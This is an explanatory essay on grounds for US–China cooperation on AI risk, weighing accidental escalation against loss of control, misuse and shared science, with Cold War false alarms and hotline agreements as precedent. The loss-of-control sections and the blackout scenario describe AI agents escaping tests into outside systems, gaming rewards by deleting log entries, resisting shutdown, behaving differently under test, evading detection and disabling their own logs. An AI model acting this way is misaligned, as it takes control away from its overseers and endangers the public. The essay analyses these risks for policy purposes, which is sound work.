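# Accidental escalation compared with other grounds for US–China cooperation on AI risk

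## Four ways to describe a danger the United States and China share

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). Officials and researchers in both countries have proposed that the two governments cooperate on its risks even while they compete over the technology. They give different reasons. Some want to avoid a war that neither government intends. Others worry about AI systems that their makers can no longer control, about terrorists or criminals obtaining dangerous models, or about how little anyone yet knows about making AI safe.

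The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). They resumed the talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and agreed that month to open a direct channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House used the term "SI incidents" and China's State Council used "AI incidents", but the two mean the same thing, because SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. Neither quoted sentence specifies what counts as an incident, which depends a good deal on one's reason for cooperating.

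### What a framing does

A framing is a way of describing a danger that specifies what caused it, who must act and what counts as a remedy. The idea comes from communication research, where Entman (1993), in *Framing*, listed four functions of a frame: defining a problem, identifying its cause, making a moral judgment and recommending a remedy. His example was the "cold war" frame in American news, which presented a civil war abroad as a problem, communist rebels as its source and American support for the other side as the solution.

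Wording alone can change a decision. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they said one programme would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but when they said 400 people would die under the same programme, 22 percent did. Entman concluded that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes.

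Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 briefing, treats each government's choice of which agency runs the AI dialogue as a signal of how it understands the problem. In Washington, the State Department's arms control bureau handles escalation and strategic stability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside the Commerce Department, tests advanced models. The National Nuclear Security Administration has checked Anthropic's models, in a classified setting, for nuclear proliferation risks. A meeting staffed by the arms control bureau will probably focus on crises, while one staffed by model testers will probably focus on test methods.

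The National Security Council and the State Department's technology envoy led the American delegation to Geneva in 2024, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Neither side sent arms controllers. The Geopolitechs post *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* takes this to mean that Beijing wanted mainly to steady the relationship, while Washington wanted to manage the technology's security risks. That is plausible, but it is an inference from the delegation lists.

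A framing also affects which events and remedies people consider. A US executive order of June 2026 sets up a classified test to identify "covered frontier models" (frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Asia Society notes that the test is chiefly about cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at designing pathogens might fall outside it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's September 2026 proposal to Chinese officials for an AI incident alert system left out American export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chinese officials had objected to those controls in Geneva. Framing the problem as incidents makes an alert system seem like a reasonable remedy and makes chips seem like a separate subject.

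### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

The oldest of the four framings takes its terms from military strategy. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. It distinguishes three mechanisms of escalation, each with its own remedy.

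Deliberate escalation happens when one side knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain, as Germany did with unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. The remedy is deterrence, which means convincing the other side that escalating would leave it worse off.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately without foreseeing how the other will interpret the act. In 1950 United Nations forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border. Their leaders had considered whether China would intervene and decided it would not. China had tried to signal that it would, but too subtly, and did not realise that the United States had missed the signal. Threats are of little use here because the side crossing a threshold does not know it exists. RAND instead recommends clarifying thresholds on all sides.

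The best-known treatment of this mechanism is Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), which argued that a conventional war in Europe could have created pressure to use nuclear weapons even if nothing malfunctioned and nobody wanted that outcome. Conventional NATO attacks on Soviet radars and missile submarines would also have weakened Moscow's ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike, so Soviet leaders might have feared that they had to use their nuclear weapons or lose them.

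Accidental escalation starts with an event that no government intended, such as a malfunction, a navigation error or an unauthorised act by soldiers. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. The remedy is mostly for each government to manage its own forces through reliable equipment, training and clear rules of engagement.

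The accident framing is the view that accidental and inadvertent escalation, including miscalculation, is the common danger on which to build cooperation. AI could combine the two in a single event if a system failed in one country and officials in the other misjudged the failure. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that an erroneous warning or an unintended cyber action by an AI system could easily look like hostile conduct, and that a government might have little time to tell a failure from an attack.

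Writers on AI use these words differently. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) counts any malfunction of an AI system as an accident, whether or not it leads to conflict, and uses "inadvertent escalation" only for cases where leaders or operators use AI inappropriately. Two officials could therefore agree to prevent "AI accidents" but mean different things by it.

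The usual instrument under this framing is the confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that makes a rival's conduct easier to understand. Cold War examples include direct lines for nuclear crises and invitations to observe military exercises. The measures Shoker and colleagues list for AI include crisis hotlines and sharing incident reports, and they note that companies could carry out some of these measures themselves.

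### Loss of control, misuse and shared science

Loss of control means an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it, with no clear way to regain it. It can happen without a rival or a misreading, because the system itself does the damage. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compiles public statements by technical and policy leaders and finds that experts in both countries are concerned about it. If this is the shared danger, cooperation has to cover how each country builds, tests and releases its most capable models, which is much more intrusive than a hotline.

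Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. US–China discussions of misuse mainly concern non-state groups seeking biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The matching policy is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading to more states or to such groups. In a May 2026 television interview reproduced by Geopolitechs, Bessent described the new dialogue in these terms, speaking of a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

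Nonproliferation appeals to two governments that already have powerful models because neither has to name the other as the threat or give up anything it owns. Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, so developers can't vet who uses them. Chinese companies have released open-weight models nearly as capable as the best American models, and a nonproliferation agreement that restricted them would hurt China more than the United States.

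The shared-science framing is the view that joint or parallel research on AI safety is the best ground for cooperation between rivals. Its premise is that scientists in neither country can reliably predict how a frontier model will behave. The two countries could do this research without sharing a laboratory. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish collaboration, in which parties pursue a goal jointly, from coordination, in which they agree on a goal and pursue it separately. They think common protocols and verification may suit rivals particularly well. Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, that another party does what it has promised.

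Scientists from the two countries already meet in Track II dialogues, which are talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Participants cannot bind their governments, which is part of why they can talk. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites the International Dialogues on AI Safety as an example. Its participants have agreed on "red lines" for AI systems, including autonomous replication and the deception of regulators.

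In practice, people combine these framings. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects Chinese views from May 2026, and Xiao's contribution alone covers misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions that look like attacks, and technical exchanges on testing. The differences between the four framings are clearer when all of them are applied to the same event.

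### One blackout, four descriptions

This case is hypothetical, though AI agents have already got out of tests and into outside systems. An American company is testing an agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own by operating software. The engineers have told it to look for weaknesses in a simulated electricity grid, but somebody has left an internet connection open. The agent gets into the control systems of a real power company in a Chinese province, and two cities lose power. The engineers take nine hours to find every machine the agent is using and stop it. The Chinese operators see an intrusion from American servers, but no American official knew about the test.

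Under the accident framing, the greatest danger that night is that Chinese leaders may conclude that the blackout is an attack, perhaps the opening of a larger one, and hit back. To prevent this, an American official calls a Chinese counterpart to explain that the agent came from a company, that nobody ordered the intrusion, and which connections to cut. The two governments need to have set up a channel for that call beforehand. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that at their September 2026 summit they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and, separately, on a memorandum about crisis communication between their militaries.

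A call has limits. An attacker would also say that it was an accident, so the Chinese side needs some reason to believe the caller. Even if the call works and nobody retaliates, it doesn't prevent the company from running the same test the following week.

People who worry about loss of control would start with the nine hours during which the people responsible for the agent had no clear way to stop it. To them, the event would have been just as alarming if the lights had gone out in Ohio, and the misreading in Beijing is a side effect. They would ask for a limit on development that bars any company, American or Chinese, from training or testing agents above some level of ability until it can show that it can contain them. The company's managers would have to act, as would whichever regulator can order them to stop.

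Nobody meant any harm in this case, so supporters of the misuse framing would focus on what the agent can do. A model that can black out two cities by mistake can also do it on instruction, and a criminal group that stole it would have a weapon. Supporters would call for protecting the model's parameters from theft, checking who may use it, and not publicly releasing models with the same ability. Security agencies and the companies' own security staff would do most of the work. The American company could keep the agent and go on improving it.

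Treating the danger as a shared scientific problem leads to a slower response. The engineers believed their test was sealed, and they had no reliable way to find out that it was not, or to predict what the agent would do once outside. Chinese laboratories presumably have the same gap. So researchers from both countries should work on testing and containment, together or in parallel, and publish what they learn. This would not help the two cities that night, but it might do more than a phone call to prevent the next blackout.

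Governments could in principle do all four things, but the four conflict. The Chinese operators would want to know exactly how the agent broke in, while officials guarding a dangerous capability would want to tell them as little as possible. Joint research raises the same problem because it can expose sensitive information, which Bucknall and colleagues list among the risks of working with a rival. A limit on development would deny both governments capabilities that the nonproliferation approach lets them keep.

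### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about how closely other AI dangers resemble accidental escalation. In an escalation accident, two wary governments have too little time to interpret an event neither intended, and good information can stop the escalation. The blackout fits that description, but a pandemic that a terrorist group started with a model's help does not, nor does an AI system that keeps escaping its developers' control however well the two governments communicate. Escalation accidents may also be uncommon, since CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, cautions that truly inadvertent wars are rare.

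A second dispute is over whether describing AI risk as a risk of accidental war would narrow the talks too much. Diplomats may end up discussing only nuclear command and military crises, while most of the development that worries the other camps happens in private companies. On the other hand, a modest start on military issues may make wider talks possible.

The last question is what a rival will accept and whether it will then comply. A phone line costs little, and either side can test whether the other answers. A limit on development could make a country lose its lead, and a government that agreed to one would want a way to tell whether the other side was cheating.

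## The case for accidental escalation as the common danger

A war that neither government chose, started by a broken sensor or a misread manoeuvre, gives neither side anything it wanted, so both have a reason to prevent it even if they disagree about almost everything else. On this view, the United States and China can cooperate without trusting each other, sharing values or accepting limits on their own power.

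CNAS (2026) made this case in May. It expects the two countries to remain fierce rivals, with no prospect of settling their disagreements, but calls military AI the most tractable subject for talks because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation. It thinks talks would, at best, keep AI from setting off a crisis and help leaders stop one that had begun. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, wrote that AI talks in general required mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. That condition is probably easiest to meet when the subject is accidental war.

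Formal treaties are in poor shape. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 and has no successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from that failure. The centre doubts that superpower arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers. It proposes working on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons, because worry about AI has already led to modest progress there outside formal arms control.

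The argument only works if Beijing sees the same danger, and Chinese officials have been describing it for years. In December 2021, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to a United Nations weapons conference in Geneva. It was China's first position paper on military AI, according to *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (Zhao, 2021). The ministry asks countries, especially major ones, to prevent "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts. It also wants weapons to stay under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time.

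Much of the ministry's paper covers other concerns. It tells countries not to seek absolute military advantage, not to use AI in pursuit of hegemony and to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology, all of which reads as criticism of the United States. Miscalculation is probably the concern an American official could most easily accept. Chinese experts also raise it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the risk of miscalculation or escalation was the reason they gave most often when arguing that AI would undermine strategic stability.

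### A false alarm from a warning system

Early on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Officers at NORAD, the command that ran the warning sensors, said they could see no missiles. The display cleared, then showed incoming land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's command post also received a warning.

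Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, traced the alarm to a faulty chip. NORAD continually sent the other command posts test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was replacing some of those zeros with 2s. Officers recognised the mistake within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the pattern of launches made no sense and the command posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The senators concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war.

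A warning system that relied on AI could fail in a way that is harder to spot. Suppose a country uses a machine-learning model to merge satellite, radar and intelligence data into one estimate of whether an attack is under way. An event unlike the model's training data, perhaps an unusual rocket test, is then rated as an attack. Unlike the stray 2s, this mistake would give every command post the same plausible picture. An officer who wanted to check it against the sensors might find only data that the model had already interpreted.

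The officer must then decide whether to overrule the machine. People often defer to automated systems even when they have grounds for doubt, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes the Soviet alarm of September 1983 as the most famous near-accident involving automation. A satellite system reported five American missiles with the "highest" confidence, a siren sounded and a red screen flashed. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors, but another officer might have trusted the system.

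If the officer believes the machine's warning, forces go on alert. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* describes how such an alert can escalate. The other side detects it and raises its own alert, which the first side takes as confirmation of the original warning. By then the two militaries are reacting to each other more than to the software error.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep a human in charge of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. This does not prevent accidental escalation, because that person still acts on what the software reports. Better engineering may not prevent it either. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) treats some of the risks as inherent in machine learning, though it accepts that AI could help with maintenance and planning for nuclear forces.

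### How dangerous the Cold War alarms were

American warning systems regularly produced readings that officers had to check. When sensors picked up something that looked like a launch, the command posts held a conference call. Hart and Goldwater count 78 calls in 1979 about detections that might have threatened North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980. They also count 3,703 routine calls over those eighteen months. Four alarms in that period were serious enough to bring in more senior officials. In one, in October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a rocket body in a decaying orbit for a submarine-launched missile.

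The worst of the four came on 9 November 1979, when someone accidentally fed simulated data into NORAD's live computers and the screens showed a mass attack. American bomber and missile forces went on full alert (Kimball 2019, *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*). Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to phone President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

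Figures for the longer period are rougher. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in their *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"*, report between 43 and 255 evaluation calls a year from 1977 to 1983. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite the Center for Defense Information's count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms from 1977 to 1984, or nearly three a week. No American alarm is known to have reached the final stage, a conference that would have included the president.

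Hart and Goldwater found this reassuring, since people caught the errors every time. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, drew the opposite conclusion from NORAD's data. They assumed that in a serious crisis each superpower would adopt a policy of launching on warning, before any warhead had landed. A lengthy crisis would then have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm bad enough to trigger a strategic attack.

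The two readings differ mainly over how a crisis affects the people checking warnings. Barrett and colleagues explain that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of the three justified a high-confidence warning. When intelligence gave no reason to expect an attack, satellites and radars both had to indicate one. In a crisis, intelligence already pointed to war, so a false alarm from either was enough. NORAD was even prepared to count a sensor that stopped working as a sign of attack.

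The estimate of one half still rests on the assumption about launching on warning, but Soviet practice was different. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a procedure with a deliberate wait for confirmation. In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the leaders could issue a preliminary command that connected the system, but the General Staff would then wait, normally until it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The popular story that Petrov personally prevented a nuclear war is therefore doubtful, because if he had reported the alarm as genuine, his superiors would probably have waited for explosions, and there would have been none.

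That reassurance may not last. Russian doctrine has mentioned launch on warning as an option since 2020, though Podvig thinks the procedures have probably changed little. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is also working towards the ability to launch on warning.

### A cyber operation by an AI agent

Cyber operations are a second route to accidental escalation. A military or intelligence agency might assign an AI agent to find weaknesses in an adversary's networks. The agent could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under a third party's control, and enter a network that carries orders to nuclear forces. Defenders who discovered it would have trouble telling what it was for, because reading messages requires much the same access as blocking them. This ambiguity exists even when every machine works. In a crisis, the defenders may conclude that the other side is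 trying to cut their leaders off from their weapons before striking.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, whose proposals appear in the Reuters report *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), worries about automatic defences. One country's defensive AI, rather than its human defenders, could react to suspicious activity, and the other country could mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate. The exchange could then move too fast for anyone to explain what had happened. The US and Chinese experts cited in the report think leaders could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

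AI may also make it harder to establish who did what. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) list the loss of confident attribution as one way deterrence could fail, since an aggressor who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. Without confident attribution, a government that had done nothing wrong also could not prove that an attack had come from somebody else, or that its own agent had acted without orders.

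### Collisions and shots involving uncrewed vehicles

Chinese and American forces already operate close to each other around Taiwan and in the South China Sea. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and the two governments took eleven days to arrange the American crew's release. As more of the ships and aircraft in such encounters operate without crews, software will make more of the decisions about how close to pass and how to react.

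*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that weapons using AI for targeting or battlefield decisions are unreliable in unfamiliar environments and could cause escalation that nobody anticipated. Suppose an uncrewed American patrol boat mistook an approaching Chinese drone for an attacker and fired on it. The Chinese commander would have to guess whether Americans had decided to fire. No captain would be on board to answer a radio call, and the boat's operators might need hours to work out why it fired. If both navies sent crewed ships to the area in the meantime, a second mistake could kill people.

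Attempts to calm a crisis may also fail. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams. The Americans thought they were signalling restraint, but the Chinese saw preparations for combat, a misunderstanding that didn't require any machine to malfunction.

Still, real encounters with drones suggest that this route is less dangerous than the others. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Trump approved a retaliatory strike but called it off, saying that killing some 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023, a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, which led only to diplomatic protests. A leader who has lost only a machine finds it easier to wait for an explanation. The danger is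 greater if uncrewed vehicles fire on crewed ones, or if governments take more risks because their own crews are not in danger.

### Less time to decide in a nuclear crisis

The danger of all these errors depends on how much time people have to catch them. In June 1980, the officers had the few minutes they needed to see that their screens were wrong. Land-based missiles take about half an hour to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, but detection, assessment and sending orders take up much of that time. Barrett and colleagues' best guess is that American leaders facing land-based missiles would have roughly 15 to 20 minutes left to make an informed decision, depending on when they were prepared to launch. For missiles from nearby submarines, they estimate that American leaders would have about three minutes at most and Russian leaders effectively none.

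AI might shorten the time leaders have to decide, not by making missiles faster but by changing what each side fears. If one country uses AI to find mobile launchers and plan strikes more quickly, its rival may come under the use-or-lose pressure that Posen described. The rival then cuts steps from its own procedures, gives lower-ranking commanders the authority to act or automates part of the work. These changes are reasonable protection against a surprise attack, but they leave less time to discover that an alarm is false. The first country sees its rival preparing to launch sooner and does the same.

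AI could also give leaders more time to decide. If an analyst gets an accurate assessment in one minute instead of five, the president has four more minutes to consider it, and Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that AI could help governments manage crises. Whether AI has this effect depends on whether governments use the time they save to think or to act before the other side does.

Soviet planners dealt with short warning times by building hardened silos and several backup command centres, so that enough missiles would survive an attack and Moscow would not need to launch at once. But Podvig notes that Moscow never tried to explain these procedures to Washington, where officials took the building programme for an attempt to gain a first-strike capability. He also doubts that the Americans would have believed an explanation. Even so, supporters of the accident framing hope regular contact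 could reduce misunderstandings of this kind.

### What Washington and Moscow agreed

Supporters of this framing can point to a long record of rivals cooperating to prevent accidental escalation. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to encode, send and translate. On 20 June 1963, their governments agreed to install a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The hotline carried text by teletype, which gave each leader time to think before answering.

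The Washington–Moscow hotline had its first real test in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American carrier aircraft flew to investigate. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. The two governments later used the line dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. They also added satellite circuits and fax machines, but the line's purpose stayed much the same.

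On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If an unexplained incident might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, each would notify the other at once and try to make its own weapon harmless. Each would also notify the other if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and would give advance notice of missile launches that went beyond its territory in the other's direction.

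The 1971 agreement is probably the closest Cold War model for one on AI incidents, since it covers malfunctions, unauthorised acts and events that the reporting government cannot yet explain. It was left open-ended, and later officials built on it. In 1976 the two sides agreed on NUCFLASH messaging, named after the American military's code word for a nuclear accident that could start a war. The text was first published in the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. Launch notices became routine, and in 1988 the two governments extended them to all launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles.

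The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972 dealt with a more everyday danger. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been shadowing and harassing one another for years, and some had collided. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships. It also set up yearly meetings at which naval officers reviewed the previous year's incidents. Those meetings largely continued through the bad relations of the early 1980s, and serious incidents became less common.

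This agreement spread further than the hotline did. A 1973 protocol protected civilian ships from simulated attacks, and several other Western navies later made similar agreements with Moscow. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union extended the idea to all their armed forces, with rules against dangerous use of lasers and harmful interference with command networks. The drafters of the rule on command networks had radio jamming in mind rather than software, but the rule partly overlaps with current proposals about AI and cyberattacks.

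On 15 September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Each government opened an office in its capital, staffed around the clock, to exchange notices of missile launches over a dedicated data link. Leaders kept the hotline for emergencies. The centers soon began handling the notices that new arms treaties required, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the link for cyber incidents too. The Obama administration reportedly used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election, which was a deliberate act rather than an accident.

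Bitter rivals were willing to sign, use and expand these agreements, though nobody can show that any of them prevented a war. Most of the additions were still limited to military matters, and the large cuts in nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War resulted more from political change in Moscow than from the hotline or the naval talks.

### Proposals for Washington and Beijing

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, applies this history to the US–China channel for AI incidents and the dialogue that the two governments announced in September. She thinks people should judge them as confidence-building measures. They would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them. On her account, both governments must weigh the military advantages they want from AI against their worries about its effect on decisions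 about nuclear weapons. She adds that Beijing alone also worries about the security of the Communist Party's rule. The Cold War offers some guidance, she writes, but the present rivalry and the nature of AI create new problems and new opportunities.

Other proposals would add rules of conduct. *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, pairs an American essay by Melanie Sisson with a Chinese one by Jiang. Both took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. As Baptista and Chen report, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare.

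Sisson's rule is meant to prevent only attacks that no government decided on. Either country could still attack the other's command systems if a person gave the order. Jiang sees a weakness in such rules, because two governments can both promise "meaningful human control" and mean very different amounts of machine autonomy. He asks for a shared definition and for a military hotline on which one side could report that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Neither government has publicly endorsed the essays.

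A new line would need people who understand what they are reporting. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that existing channels lack technical expertise and are too slow, noting that the defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. An officer who calls to report that an AI agent has escaped from a test may reach someone who doesn't know which questions to ask.

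This is a reason to talk before anything goes wrong. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) recommend doing so in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, a post for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology written after the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest a standing forum based on lessons from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They find that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in attending.

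Perry World House thinks people overstate the risk that AI will change too fast for agreements to keep up. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so an agreement reached now would still apply to systems coming into use. The large role of private companies may even help, because some of their standards and testing methods are already public and diplomats can refer to them without exposing a secret weapons programme.

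Choosing which accidents to prepare for is harder. An earlier pair of essays, published as Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, separates measures that make an AI-powered military crisis less likely from those that limit the damage if one happens. But Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, notes, as Sisson had conceded, that there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of any particular kind of AI-powered crisis. Cold War negotiators could count collisions and false alarms, while their successors are working largely from plausible scenarios, including the ones above. That may be a reason to prefer a general-purpose channel to detailed rules about any one scenario.

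### The objection that these measures limit nothing

A sceptic could accept all this and still think the results too weak to matter. Under a confidence-building measure, each country remains free to build unreliable warning systems, deploy agents in the other's networks and shorten its own decision time. A government that breaks its promise to call faces no penalty. Lonergan doesn't dispute these facts, and writes that the September arrangements are not arms control because they contain no means of enforcement or verification.

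Supporters argue that rivals accept measures such as hotlines because they risk little by doing so. A cap on weapons requires inspections that expose secrets, but a government that agrees to a hotline loses nothing if the other side turns out to be dishonest. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, while both were rapidly building missiles. They didn't sign a treaty limiting those missiles until 1972.

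The reply explains why governments sign, but it is less certain that they will act on their promises. Governments can easily ignore a promise that was easy to make, and Chinese officials have left American crisis calls unanswered before. But enforcement matters less in a true accident than it would for an arms limit. A government whose drone has fired by mistake has its own reason to tell its rival as soon as possible, since it will suffer if the rival retaliates. It no longer has that reason if it would rather keep its rival uncertain.

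## The case for loss of control as the common danger

An AI system that its developers cannot stop threatens them and their rivals alike, and it could do damage in peacetime, even with no missiles on alert. A hotline would not restrain it. Supporters of the loss-of-control framing conclude that the system itself is a common adversary of the two countries.

The risk of losing control of AI gives each government a direct interest in how the other's companies work. An American official who fears loss of control wants to know how a Chinese company tests its models, and should want those tests to be good, while one who fears accidental war wants to know how a Chinese commander will interpret an incident.

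Suppose, for illustration, that each country's companies have a 5 percent chance per year of losing control of a system badly enough to do grave harm in both countries, and that the two chances are independent. Each country then faces a yearly risk of about 9.8 percent. If American companies reduced their chance to 1 percent and Chinese companies changed nothing, Americans would still face a risk of about 6 percent. If Chinese companies did the same, the risk would fall to about 2 percent.

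### How a system could escape its developers' control

The argument starts with AI agents, which can do harm directly. An agent with passwords, a budget and permission to run code can act faster than a person can review its work, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does no harm until somebody acts on it. Companies give agents this access because it makes them useful.

Developers train an agent by rewarding behaviour that scores well rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may learn something they did not intend. Suppose a company trains an agent to keep a website running and scores it by the number of outages in a log. The agent might learn to prevent outages or to delete entries from the log, and either would give it a perfect score. An agent is also more likely to reach almost any goal if it keeps running and has more computing power. It might therefore work around attempts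 to shut it down, even without being trained to and without anything like malice or consciousness.

Developers want to catch this before release, but they judge a model largely by its behaviour in tests, and a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, said in September 2026 that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

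The problem may get harder because AI already does part of the work of building its successors. If models improve themselves without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, their abilities could outgrow the methods for checking them. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making a system's goals match what its developers intend). He wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning systems far more capable than people, though he considers the risk from current models low.

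Borders would offer little protection against a loss of control. An AI agent that escaped from an American company's computers could run copies of itself on rented servers in several countries, where the company could not switch them off. Banks, hospitals and power companies in different countries also use some of the same software, so an attack that worked in one country could work in another.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Agents exist, training does produce behaviour that developers did not intend, and in 2026 several companies' agents entered outside systems without permission. The final step is the least certain, because a system would have to keep evading its developers after they noticed the problem, and do so on a scale that endangered whole countries.

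### From a conversation to a slower frontier

People who accept this argument ask governments for very different things. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) ask mainly for structured talks. The three Americans spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, where they gave talks on loss of control at two conferences and discussed it privately with researchers, officials and people from industry. They define it as the risk that AI systems become too autonomous and capable for people to oversee and correct reliably. By that definition, a company could lose control of a system that never left the company's servers.

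Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, used Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Karson Elmgren described technical methods such as layered monitoring and using AI to help oversee AI. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who served on the National Security Council staff, presented indications and warning, a method in which intelligence analysts list in advance the signs that would precede an attack and then watch for them. For AI, such signs might include an agent copying its own parameters or turning off the logs of its actions.

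Kelly and colleagues came home convinced that the two countries have a basis for talks, and they argue that cooperating with China is a strategic choice rather than a concession. But they name no Chinese official and describe no offer from Beijing, so their trip is better evidence that Chinese experts will discuss the subject than that the government will act on it.

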